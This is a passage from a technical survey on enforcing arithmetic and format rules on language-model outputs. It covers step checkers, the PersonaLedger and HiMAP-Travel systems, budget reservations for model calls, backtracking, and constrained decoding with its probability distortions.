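When the solver has to search, it may run out of time. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of failed search. If the search covers every reachable state without finding a completion, none exists, but if it hits its limit first, one may still exist. A checker needs a policy for the second case, since accepting the step risks a dead end and rejecting it may block a good plan.

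### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the rules it encodes, and complete if it never rejects one that satisfies them. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Ligatti and his co-authors set two similar standards for monitors, soundness and transparency. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of every sequence that already obeys the rules.

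For a partial sequence, the question is whether it can still become a valid whole. The ten-day budget shows both errors:

| Checker | $700 spent before the rent | $550 spent before the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only the total | Accepts a dead end | Accepts correctly |
| Reserves $400 | Rejects correctly | Accepts correctly |
| Reserves $500 | Rejects correctly | Rejects a valid plan |

The checker that tests only the total is still sound for finished budgets, because it would reject the rent payment on day ten, but it wrongly lets the model continue until then.

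When an exact answer would take too long to compute, a lower and an upper estimate of the remaining cost can settle most cases. Suppose a traveller has five nights left to book and the cheapest room anywhere costs $60, so the rest of the trip costs at least $300. The program has found one complete plan for those nights, at $410. If a proposed step leaves $250, the checker can safely reject it, and if it leaves $450, the checker can accept it. Only amounts from $300 up to $410 require a search. Requiring only $300 would never reject a workable step but would let some dead ends through, while requiring $410 would block every dead end but reject some workable steps.

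For ledgers, exact arithmetic often makes a checker both sound and complete. Achieving both is much harder for AI agents in general. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable, and faithful to the meaning of the requirements while still leaving the agent useful.

### Rounding and time windows

A test can reject correct work because of rounding. Three equal budget shares of 33.3% add up to 99.9%, so a rule that requires exactly 100% rejects them. Rounding to one decimal place changes each share by at most 0.05 points, which justifies a tolerance of 0.15 points for three shares. It is safer to store money in whole cents, because computers can't represent most decimal fractions exactly in binary. In many programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test that checks whether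 the sum equals 0.3 fails.

Tolerances can also allow drift. Suppose a checker accepts printed balances that are off by up to one cent. If it calculates each balance from the previous printed one, the errors can add up to $3.65 over 365 lines. Calculating from its own stored balance instead keeps every accepted balance within one cent of the correct figure. A credit limit needs no tolerance, since allowing $5 over a $2,000 limit raises the limit to $2,005.

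Time windows are another source of ambiguity. "No more than $500 a week" could mean a calendar week or any seven consecutive days. If the calendar week starts on Monday, someone who spends $450 on Sunday and $450 the next day satisfies the first version but breaks the second. For calendar weeks, the checker stores one total and resets it every Monday, while for a moving window it must store the amounts for each of the last six days. The rule should also specify whether a bill "due by the 15th" can be paid on the 15th, and in which time zone.

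### Rules that conflict

Rules that are reasonable individually may be impossible to satisfy together. If an $80 bill is due on the 15th, the account holds $50 and must not go below zero, and wages arrive on the 16th, every possible ledger breaks a rule. No monitor can enforce such a set of rules, because there is no valid ledger to let through. A checker that looks for valid completions can find the conflict by running on the empty ledger before the model writes anything.

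A person then has to decide which rule to relax, because leaving that decision to the model would turn a hard constraint into a preference. For example, the deadline could become "pay by the 15th, or by the 20th with a $25 late fee".

Analysing rules in advance can be far harder than applying them to one step. Ray shows that no program can decide, for every policy with two counters that can go up and down, even whether the policy is trivial. Basin and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether a monitor can enforce a rule if the rule language is expressive enough. A ledger's cash and card balances are also counters that go up and down, but upper and lower limits on both and a fixed last day leave a finite number of cases, so a program can in principle check them all.

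### Requirements that resist formal statement

"Buy groceries at a realistic frequency" has no obvious g. One option is to substitute a rule that a program can check, such as requiring at least three days between grocery trips. That rule would reject a next-day trip for forgotten milk and accept a $900 trip every three days. Another option is to have a second model judge the output, which Ray treats as unavoidable for rules such as "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient". The second model makes mistakes, and a stricter one catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. The guarantee for the arithmetic rules doesn't cover its judgements.

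Even a rule with a clear formula may not capture what its author meant. Schneider discusses a rule that a program must send no messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. In a card ledger, a limit rule that counts only purchases would miss interest and fees. A checker could then be sound and still accept a ledger that takes the card over its limit, because soundness concerns only the rules as written.

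Language models can draft formal rules from a plain description, but the drafts need careful reading. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, the standard planning language, had the right meaning. This is only one benchmark, and the card ledger's rules are simpler than most planning problems. Schneider advises working out what the formal version implies in particular scenarios and comparing the results with the original requirement. For the card limit, one useful scenario is a $30 interest charge on a balance of $1,990.

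## Keeping the state outside the model and checking each step

The rules in the previous section need a program that applies them while the model writes. PersonaLedger, the generator of artificial card histories mentioned earlier, is an example. Yuan and colleagues, most of them at the bank Capital One, built it because privacy rules keep real transaction records away from most researchers. They wanted a language model's variety, such as new parents who buy diapers and students who buy textbooks, without trusting the model to do the accounts.

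### Three failures without a program

They first had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, write a ledger from a plain prompt. The simulated customer bought groceries far too often. Subscriptions appeared once but didn't renew in the next billing cycle. The customer also overpaid the card because the model miscalculated the balance.

The published extract has 20 entries over nine days. Six are trips to the same supermarket, costing $872.94 in total. On 5 July the customer pays $1,500 to the card, although the purchases listed up to then come to only $698.18. The extract has no opening balance, so the exact overpayment isn't clear, and it ends too early to show the missing renewals. Its second and third entries are in the wrong order, with a sandwich at 12:45 listed after a supermarket trip at 18:00.

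These failures need different remedies. A program can catch the overpayment by recalculating the balance, but a missing renewal leaves no incorrect line to detect, and a sixth trip to the supermarket breaks no accounting rule.

### One simulated day

Each customer in PersonaLedger starts as a persona, a written profile of a person's age, work, hobbies and habits. Llama-3.3-70B infers a financial profile from it, including an income level, a credit limit and a list of regular bills. A program then repeats the same cycle for every simulated day:

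1. The program writes a prompt from the current state, the calendar and the last seven days of conversation.
2. The model describes the customer's day and proposes transactions to match.
3. The program tests the proposals and recalculates the balances.
4. If a test fails, the program returns a message called next_prompt, which identifies the problem and asks for a correction. If every test passes, it updates the state and moves on to the next day.

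In one example, a man without a car gets a ride to a sports bar on New Year's Day and later orders a pizza. The ledger has matching entries of $11.52 for Uber, $28.74 at the bar and $23.49 for the pizza.

Dropping conversation older than seven days is safe because the program keeps the balance and the unpaid bills. Deleting old turns also seemed to reduce self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. It may do the same in PersonaLedger, but nobody has tested this.

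Five rules cover the accounts.

| Rule | What the program enforces |
|---|---|
| Cash | New cash = old cash + income − payments |
| Card balance | New balance = old balance + spending − payments + interest + fees, and it must stay between zero and the credit limit |
| Due dates | The customer must pay by the due date, or the next plan must include a late fee and interest |
| Subscriptions | Every active subscription appears in each billing period until the customer cancels or pauses it |
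| Liquidity | Over a chosen period, spending can't exceed starting cash, income and available credit combined |

The lower limit on the card balance prevents the overpayment. If a customer owes $698.18 and the model proposes to pay $1,500, the new balance would be −$801.82, so the program rejects the payment.

The due-date rule is less strict than the one in the previous section, which blocked all later entries while a bill was unpaid. Here a customer can pay late, and the ledger records the penalty. This suits a simulation because real people sometimes pay late, but a company that must pay its own bills on time would need the stricter rule. The liquidity rule uses totals for the whole period, so it can miss a bill that falls due before the wages arrive.

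Customers can still run out of money. Every day has a 10% chance of a large unexpected expense, such as a broken appliance. At that rate a customer would have about 36 a year, although Yuan and colleagues call these expenses occasional. If the account balance falls below the overdraft limit, the simulation ends and the program labels the customer illiquid. The finished dataset has 1,343 illiquid customers, or 5.7%.

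For groceries, the program mostly supplies information. It tracks when the customer last bought food or fuel and uses those dates to keep the trips at a realistic frequency.

The dataset contains about 30 million transactions from 23,000 customers, an average of 1,242 each over about two years. Without checks, a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each line right, independently of the others, would produce an error-free ledger of that average length only 29% of the time.

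Yuan and colleagues describe the timing of the checks in two ways. In their introduction, the model proposes one transaction at a time, with an update after each, but in their detailed account it proposes a whole day of transactions. If one of several purchases breaks a rule, a check on the whole day may send the valid ones back too. This probably made little difference to the dataset, because its customers average only about 1.5 everyday purchases a day.

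### Why the program writes the subscriptions

The program charges subscriptions and regular bills itself, without using the model. One simulated customer, a 72-year-old retired manager, pays $12.99 for a golf streaming service on the 5th of each month, $30 for a woodworking magazine every three months, about $800 for home insurance every six months, and $1,500 in property tax once a year. The model's context holds only the last week of conversation, so when an insurance payment is due, the previous one has been out of context for months.

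The profile already fixes the merchant, the date and the amount, so even a model that remembered everything would have nothing to decide here. Some bills vary, such as electricity, which averages $120 with a standard deviation of $30, but a program can draw a random amount as well as a model can.

The program writes recurring charges itself and notifies the model on the day, which takes less work than leaving them to the model and checking afterwards. To notice a missing insurance payment, the program would need the schedule anyway. It would then have to reject the plan, ask for the payment, and check that the model entered it once and with the right amount. Recurring charges make up 4.3 million of the entries, or 13.9%, and the model cannot omit any of them.

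A program that handles subscriptions also has to detect new ones. On the New Year's Day described above, the man buys a $14.95 subscription to a Spanish-learning tool, but the ledger lists it under shopping. Unless the program identifies the purchase as a subscription and adds it to the schedule, the subscription won't renew, which is the failure the schedule was supposed to prevent.

### What the evidence for PersonaLedger supports

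If the code is correct, no ledger that the program accepts can exceed its credit limit. Yuan and colleagues do not report violation rates with and without the program, so how much it improves on a model working alone is unknown. The three failures come from a case study of one older open model, and the best current models might make far fewer of these mistakes.

The released logs record every check, so someone could count how often the program rejected a plan. A full comparison would also need the same model to write ledgers for the same customers without checks.

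Correct accounts can still be unrealistic. In *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators*, Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built personas from the statistics of 2,000 cardholders, with random noise added to protect privacy, and gave the personas to PersonaLedger. They then measured how much the generated transactions differed from the originals, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. PersonaLedger scored between 0.30 and 0.34, compared with 0.05 for a standard statistical method that generated transactions directly.

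Its customers shopped mostly between 9 am and 2 pm, and about 80% of them were retired, compared with about 50% in the original data. A retired person who buys groceries at 11 am breaks no accounting rule, so a program that checks one ledger at a time can't detect this skew. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical method, because Bouzid and colleagues chose a simple 12-feature format that suited it. The "real" transactions also came from an earlier simulation, so the scores measure agreement with that simulation rather than with actual shoppers.

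### A shared record for several planners

PersonaLedger uses one model to work through the days in order, whereas *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) gives each day of a trip to a separate planner, so that Monday's search results and mistakes don't fill the context for planning Friday. A coordinator first chooses the cities and assigns the days, and then up to three planners work at once. The coordinator and planners are the same small model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, under different prompts.

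Planners that can't access each other's work could spend the same money twice or book the same restaurant. A program therefore keeps a shared record of the total spent, the restaurants and attractions already chosen, and the mode of transport between cities. The program offers four operations.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Check | Tests a proposal and leaves the record unchanged |
| Commit | Enters the proposal in the record if the result obeys the rules, and otherwise rejects it |
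| Checkpoint | Saves a copy of the record |
| Rollback | Restores the saved copy |

Suppose $300 is left and two planners each want to spend $200. If both check the budget before either records its expense, both proposals pass and the trip ends up $100 over budget. To prevent this, the program locks the record during a commit, so only one planner can change it at a time. The slower planner's commit then fails because only $100 is left.

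In one three-day trip with a $1,700 budget, the first day's planner chose a $474 flight and the cheapest suitable room, at $210, and skipped the meals. The recorded balance for the other days was then $1,016.

A planner that can't complete its day reports the type of problem and any shortfall in money to the coordinator. The program cancels the other planners and restores the record, and the coordinator tries again, up to three times in all. In one case, a party of eight had $6,500 and needed rooms that accepted young children. The second day's planner stopped after ten errors, so the coordinator moved the trip from Baltimore to Salisbury, Maryland.

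Bui and colleagues call this process bargaining, but it doesn't reallocate money. The coordinator gives each planner a suggested budget, and only the total is binding. In the Baltimore case, the coordinator received feedback that it could not move money between days. A planner can reject a day it can't afford, but the remedy is a cheaper city or a different route.

The record checks only the total and sets aside no money for the flight home, so the dead ends described in the previous section can still occur. The planners depend on the coordinator to choose an affordable trip initially or to start again after a failure.

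### How much the shared record helps

Bui and colleagues compared their system with DeepTravel, a planner that writes the whole trip in sequence. They trained both on the same 45 requests with the same model, training method and search tools. They then tested both on 1,000 TravelPlanner requests and averaged the results over four training runs.

| Share of plans that passed every check | DeepTravel | HiMAP-Travel |
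|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 52.7% |

The four DeepTravel runs with the larger model ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, so even the best was below HiMAP-Travel's average. This is good evidence for the design as a whole, but DeepTravel lacked the coordinator, the separate contexts and the shared record, and any of them could explain the difference. Bui and colleagues therefore removed one part of HiMAP-Travel at a time and tested on 180 other requests.

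| Part removed from HiMAP-Travel | Plans that passed every check |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Bargaining | 48.9% |
| Parallel planning | 45.6% |
| Shared record | 43.2% |
| Coordinator | 39.8% |

The appendix has slightly lower figures for the last two, 41.2% and 38.5%, but the order is the same. Without the shared record, the rate of repeated restaurants rose from 7.7% to 34.1%. Removing the coordinator hurt performance even more, even with the record still in place. In a typical failure, the first day's planner spent 55% of the budget, and the planners for later days had to skip essential bookings.

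The budget results are less convincing. On five-day trips, HiMAP-Travel was within budget on the last day 91% of the time, compared with 42% for the sequential planner. The paper also reports rates of 71% and about 96% for HiMAP-Travel. These figures may measure different things, but all fall short of the 100% expected from a record that should refuse every purchase over the total. Without the coordinator, 28.4% of plans went over budget even with the record in place.

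Bui and colleagues attribute some of the overruns to small cost-tracking errors that add up over several days, so the budget drifts even though a program keeps the total. The program adds up costs from the planners' proposals, while the benchmark calculates the final bill from its own price database, so a wrong price could pass every check. The system also returns its best attempt if all three attempts fail, which happened for 2.2% of requests.

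For the other 97.8%, every planner eventually reported that its day was feasible. Yet only 52.8% of plans passed, largely because the record covers few of TravelPlanner's 13 constraints. For example, the record doesn't cover room-type requirements, and plans met those only 43% of the time.

### Compared with checking the finished plan

Another approach is to write a complete plan before looking for errors. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to work out a trip's constraints, criticise complete plans and revise them. HiMAP-Travel passed 17.7 percentage points more of the 1,000 test requests than *ATLAS*, but it didn't do better on every individual score.

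| Share of plans | HiMAP-Travel | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 52.7% | 35.0% |
| Met all hard constraints | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Met all common-sense constraints | 67.0% | 40.5% |

ATLAS did better on the hard constraints, which include the budget. HiMAP-Travel's lead comes from common-sense requirements, such as a sensible route and complete information for every day, and its shared record doesn't check most of these. The systems also used different models. Bui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for this benchmark and took the ATLAS scores from published results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison therefore can't show whether checking during planning works better than checking afterwards.

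The tests in *ATLAS* itself are more informative about checking finished plans, because they compare methods on the same model. With ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro met all the hard constraints in 47% of plans, averaged over three levels of difficulty. With ATLAS, it met them all in 74%. The largest gain was on requests of medium difficulty, from 32% to 70%. Some of this may come from better searching or from working out the constraints first, but checking a plan after it is finished can still give good results.

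Systems that check a plan only at the end can waste time. If the first day uses up the budget, they still plan the rest of the week before detecting the problem. HiMAP-Travel took 72 seconds to plan a seven-day trip, while DeepTravel took 190 seconds, mainly because HiMAP-Travel planned several days at once. Bui and colleagues expect ATLAS to be slow too but report no timings for it.

### Reserving money before each call

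A loop that rejects and retries can also overspend on model calls, because most providers charge for each one. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which software agents ran up unexpected costs. One user of the programming tool Claude Code spent $235 in four days because the tool kept compacting its context in a loop. A user of another tool reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Khan found the cases by searching public bug reports for such problems, so they are evidence that the problems recur in many projects, but they don't measure how common the problems are.

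Software that checks the bill after each call can't stop the call that exceeds the limit. Khan's program estimates the most a call could cost and reserves that amount in advance. If the reservation would exceed the limit, the program refuses the call. After a call finishes, the program releases the unused part of the reservation.

With a two-cent cap, five existing setups overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's program never did. Three of the five limited the number of steps rather than the cost, and the other two checked the cost too late. The runs were nearly identical because the temperature was zero, but Khan's program also stayed under its cap in 160 more varied runs.

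Agents that share one budget can also run into the problem that HiMAP-Travel's lock prevents. Khan tested this with three agents that each had one call to make. Each call cost 23 units, at $0.00001 per unit, and the program estimated 31 units per call.

| Arrangement | Cap | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
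| Separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three agents read the budget as unspent and went ahead. When a lock was added, the first agent reserved 31 units, and a second reservation would have exceeded the budget by bringing the total to 62. Giving each agent a separate share of the budget also prevented overspending, but the shares of 20 units were too small for any call. Fixed daily budgets for a trip would have the same drawback, since an expensive flight might exceed the budget for its day even if it fit within the budget for the whole trip.

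Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects the unlocked version. This protects developers who forget the lock when several agents share a budget. For a single agent, an ordinary four-line counter worked just as well.

A cautious estimate also ties up money. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost on average, so it may refuse a call that the budget could have covered. For reasoning models, the estimate can be too low, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length may not include. Khan recommends using the provider's limits on reasoning for these models and keeping reservations as a second safeguard.

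### Dividing the work

The number of acceptable answers is a good guide to dividing work between the program and the model. If the state and the rules leave only one right answer, the program should compute it. If many answers are acceptable and a program can recognise the bad ones, the model should propose an answer and the program should check it. If no written rule separates good answers from bad ones, the model should choose, though the program can supply facts that help.

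| | Card ledger | Travel plan |
|---|---|---|
| Program computes | Balances, interest, subscription charges | Prices, total cost, nights left |
| Model proposes, program checks | Purchases, size of a card payment | Flights, hotels, restaurants |
| Model decides | What the customer does that day | Which sights suit the traveller |

A program that checks a balance has to calculate it first, so asking the model for the balance as well only adds a chance of error. The same is true of a subscription charge. A purchase is different, because a program can reject $620 as too much but can't determine what this customer would want to buy. It could pick at random from a list, but Yuan and colleagues argue that simulators built this way produce too little variety and unrealistic combinations.

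The same kind of entry can belong in different rows. If a customer has set up automatic payment of the full card balance, only one amount is right, and the program can write the payment. If the customer pays whatever seems affordable that month, the model should choose the amount, and the program should check it against the customer's cash and the card balance.

The division of work between the program and the model can also change when results are poor. For example, PersonaLedger's customers shopped too much in the morning. If realistic times matter, a program could draw the hour from real data, instead of leaving it to the model, and ask the model what the customer bought then. Bouzid and colleagues suggest a related remedy, rejecting some of the model's proposals so that the accepted ones match the target statistics.

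The program should also get its inputs from outside the model whenever it can. In an artificial ledger, the model makes up the price of a sandwich, and there is no outside record to check it against. A hotel has a real price, so the model should propose only the hotel and the dates, and the program should look up the price before adding it to the total.

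## Choosing how often to check

PersonaLedger's program checks one simulated day at a time, while ATLAS checks a travel plan only once it is complete. A program could also check after every token. The interval affects how much the model must rewrite after an error, which rules the program can apply, and which of the many acceptable ledgers or plans the model writes.

A single token is usually too short to judge. If a ledger line so far reads "$6", the purchase could become $6.50 or $620, so a checker that runs after every token has to work out whether any valid continuation remains. If it runs after each complete step, it can compare the full amount with the spending limit. If it runs only once the document is finished, it can also test rules that depend on the whole text, but an early error may already have made everything after it wrong.

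### What retries cost

Suppose a model writes 100 steps, and each independently passes with probability 0.98. If the program checks only the finished output and the model starts again after any error, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%. The model then needs about 7.5 attempts on average, or 754 steps. If the program checks every step and the model rewrites only the ones that fail, each step takes 1/0.98 tries on average, and the whole output takes about 102 steps.

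The gap widens quickly with length. At 200 steps, whole-output retries need about 11,400 steps and single-step retries 204. The gap is small for accurate models. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, a 100-step output takes about 111 steps with whole-output retries and 100 with single-step retries.

Checks also cost something. Adding up a balance takes a program almost no time, but a route search or a second model's opinion may cost as much as generating several steps. If the checker runs after every k steps and the model rewrites any block that fails, the expected cost is

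cost = (n / pᵏ) × (1 + c/k)

Here n is the number of steps, p the step accuracy, and c the cost of one check, measured in generated steps. With n = 100 and p = 0.98, the costs are:

| Steps between checks | Free check | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 204 | 1,122 |
| 5 | 111 | 133 | 332 |
| 10 | 122 | 135 | 245 |
| 20 | 150 | 157 | 225 |
| 100 | 754 | 762 | 829 |

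If a check takes no compute, it should run after every step. The interval that minimizes total compute is about seven steps if a check takes as much compute as one step, and about 18 if it takes as much as ten. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the same trade-off in reasoning problems, where frequent checks discard errors early but add overhead. When total compute is fixed, checking more often also leaves room for fewer candidate answers (*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, 2026).

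The interval doesn't have to be regular. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested programming agents on 500 software problems. In their method, a small language model rates each action that the agent proposes. If the rating is low, the agent generates alternatives and the small model picks one. The results for an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 were:

| Method | Problems solved | Relative cost |
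|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Three complete attempts, agent's model picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Three candidates at every step, agent's model picks one | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Three candidates at every step, small model picks one | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Alternatives at only 3.4% of steps, small model picks one | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Three complete attempts, perfect choice among them | 82.2% | 3.00 |

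The differences in problems solved are mostly within the variation between runs, but the differences in cost are large, even though the figures treat the small model as free. In an earlier trial, checking only the steps where the agent was about to finish also worked well, while checking at regular intervals helped less. The last row, a hypothetical upper limit, suggests that a more reliable checker would have helped more than a better interval. A program can be that checker for arithmetic rules.

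### When retrying a single step doesn't help

The figure of 102 steps holds only if each error is visible in the step that contains it. Some errors, such as budget shares that add up to 95%, can be seen only at the end. If 13.3% of budgets meet the rule, the model still needs 7.5 complete attempts on average, however many checks the program makes along the way.

Single-step retries also fail when no valid next step remains, as in the ten-day budget with too little left for the rent. The program has to go back and undo an earlier purchase, or detect the problem before the model makes that purchase.

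Retries need to vary, because a model using greedy decoding normally proposes the same rejected step again if the prompt is unchanged. The program can raise the temperature or add the violation report to the prompt.

### The value of recognising dead ends

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses checkers that can tell whether a partial text still has a valid completion. In its simplest example, the model picks each of D tokens as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only acceptable output is all zeros. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᴰ, so checking only complete outputs and restarting after each failure takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the model on average. If the checker rejects each 1 immediately and the model retries only that token, each position takes two calls on average, or 2D in total. For 20 tokens, that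 is an average of 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

They also construct a task on which every method without such a checker needs at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls on average. The output must contain an even number of 1s, but the model's last token makes the number odd unless the preceding tokens match one secret sequence. The model's earlier choices give no clue to that sequence, so a search can only try sequences one at a time.

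These results count calls to the model but not the checker's own computation. That is reasonable for checking a card balance, but not for a puzzle like finding the invoices that add up to $10,000. Botta and colleagues use a similar puzzle to show that finding a valid output can be NP-hard even when checking a finished one is quick. A perfect checker of partial outputs would have to solve that harder problem itself.

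They therefore also tested imperfect, trained checkers with backtracking. When the checker rejects the text, the program erases the last few tokens and the model rewrites them, choosing the most probable token each time.

In one experiment, a small model had to complete sequences of brackets so that every bracket closed correctly. From points where it had previously made a mistake, it succeeded 33% of the time. Going back one token before continuing raised this to 37%, four tokens to 59%, and eight to 79%, because the mistake often began several tokens earlier. A trained checker that could order up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised the success rate to 92%. These starting points were chosen for their difficulty, so the gains were smaller on 10,000 new prompts, where a checker with shorter backtracks cut errors from 240 to 179.

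Backtracking further can make the output worse. When CodeLlama, a programming model from 2023, wrote test cases for a simple function, backtracking by four tokens raised the share of distinct, correct cases from 66.0% to 71.4%, but backtracking by ten lowered it to 62.2%. With a perfect checker, the share reached only 71.9%, so the trained checker was not the main limitation. The researchers suspect that rewriting more text gave the model more chances to make new mistakes.

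In a ledger, the program would erase whole entries and restore the balance and unpaid bills from a saved copy. It should go back to the purchase that used up the rent money, but no further.

### Backtracking at random

A trained checker often gives a rating instead of a yes or no, estimating how likely the model is to finish acceptably from the current text. One way to use the rating is to pick each token with a probability proportional to the model's own probability for that token times the rating of the resulting text. With exact ratings, every acceptable output appears as often as it should. However, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small rating errors can build up.

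In one of their examples, a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the rule forbids c. Acceptable texts should contain equal numbers of a's and b's on average. Suppose the checker overrates texts by 10% whenever they end in a. Each letter is then an a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. A text of 1,600 letters has 838 a's on average instead of 800, nearly two standard deviations too many. As in the daily spending example, the bias grows faster than the random variation as outputs get longer.

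Their method, VGB, can remove tokens as well as add them. It chooses its next move at random, with these weights:

| Move | Weight |
|---|---|
| Add a particular token | Model's probability for the token × rating of the longer text |
| Remove the last token | Rating of the current text |

Suppose the checker rates the current text at 0.6, but the weights of all possible next tokens add up to only 0.2. The checker probably overrated the current text, and VGB goes back with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%. (The full method also pauses half the time, which the mathematical proof requires.)

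VGB moves to an overrated text too often, but it also leaves that text too often because of the same overrating, and the two effects cancel in the finished outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the ratings are wrong by at most a constant factor, the probabilities of the finished outputs come arbitrarily close to the correct ones. This holds at any length, provided that the check on finished outputs is exact. For a ledger, a program can do that check.

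VGB requires a lot of extra computation. With exact ratings, it goes back as often as it goes forward, so it makes slow progress. For an output of H steps, it needs roughly H³ moves in its basic form and H² in an improved one. For 100 steps, that means about a million or 10,000 moves, ignoring constant factors, compared with 102 steps for simple retries. In their experiments, the researchers saved time by stopping at the first complete output, which gives up the guarantee. VGB is therefore hard to justify for a single valid itinerary and makes more sense where the mix of outputs matters.

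### Blocking tokens that break a rule

Constrained decoding avoids retries by stopping the model from writing invalid tokens. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero and scales up the others. Companies such as OpenAI use this to keep outputs in a required format, often JSON, a standard way of writing structured data. In a ledger, it could guarantee that every line has a date, a merchant and an amount with two decimals.

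Checking every token works less well for amounts. Suppose a card has $615 of credit left, and a model that writes one digit at a time is about to record a $620 television. The software allows the 6 and the 2, because $62 is affordable. Any third digit would bring the amount to at least $620, so the software blocks all ten digits and the ledger records a television for $62. The entry obeys the limit, but the price is wrong. A checker that waited for the whole step would have rejected the purchase, and the model could have chosen something cheaper.

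*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. Under a rule that no word may exceed five letters, a model writes "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every letter so far is allowed, but the model has no sensible way to finish the word.

### How blocking changes the probabilities

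Even when every output makes sense, blocking can produce some outputs too often and others too rarely. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rule requires exactly one 1, so the valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100. The model gives all three the same probability, so each should appear a third of the time.

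With blocking, the first digit is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time, since both can lead to a valid output. A 0 can lead to either 001 or 010, which are equally likely, while a 1 can only lead to 100. The software therefore produces 001 and 010 a quarter of the time each and 100 half the time. To produce all three equally often, the model would have to start with 0 two thirds of the time, but blocking doesn't account for there being fewer valid ways to finish after a 1.

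Retrying each token or step until it passes distorts the probabilities in the same way, as Botta and colleagues show with a similar example. The 100-step example had no distortion because every step had the same chance of passing, whatever came before. In a real ledger, earlier purchases change that chance. A simulated customer who spends heavily in the first week will have many later purchases rejected. Discarding whole ledgers would remove most such customers from a dataset, whereas rejecting single purchases keeps them all but forces their remaining spending to fit under the limit. The distortion matters for artificial data meant to resemble a population, but much less for someone who needs one good itinerary.

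### Finishing within a length limit

Ordinary constrained decoding doesn't guarantee a valid output either. JSON uses braces to mark where a group of data begins and ends. A model can keep opening new braces, each of them allowed, until it reaches its token limit with the braces still open.

Globally constrained decoding, which Dang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, blocks any token that would leave too little room to finish the output. It represents the format as a finite automaton, a set of states and the tokens that lead from one to another. The software works backwards from the acceptable final states, as with the ten-day budget, to calculate how many tokens are needed to finish from each state. As the model writes, the software allows only tokens that lead to states from which the model can finish within the remaining limit. With three tokens left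 and three braces open, for example, only a closing brace is allowed.

With a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary blocking produced valid JSON about 95% of the time, and globally constrained decoding did so 100% of the time. Compared with unconstrained writing, ordinary blocking took 8% longer and globally constrained decoding took 10% longer.

The guarantee covers only rules that fit into an automaton of manageable size. The largest one the researchers report has about 57,000 states. A card balance between zero and $2,000 has 200,001 possible values in cents, before counting unpaid bills. It is simpler to check balances with ordinary arithmetic after each step.

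Globally constrained decoding does not remove the distortion either. In the three-digit example, it still produces 100 half the time, because it checks whether a valid ending exists but not how likely the model is to write it.

### Correcting the distortion

Sequential Monte Carlo, a general statistical method, can correct the probabilities. It writes several drafts in parallel and gives each one a weight. Whenever the software blocks some tokens, it multiplies the draft's weight by the share of probability that remained allowed. In the three-digit example, this exactly cancels the distortion:

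| Output | Chance with blocking | Share allowed at each digit | Chance × shares | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The method regularly copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low weights, which tends to remove drafts heading for a dead end. The correction is approximate when there are only a few drafts.

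Calculating the allowed share normally means testing every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. This is fast for simple formats but can be very slow when the rule is an arbitrary program. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, developed by Lipkin and colleagues, draws one token and tests it. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as full blocking but usually takes two or three tests. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for full blocking.

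To estimate the allowed share, the method keeps drawing until it has found a valid token a second time. It then calculates

estimated share = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

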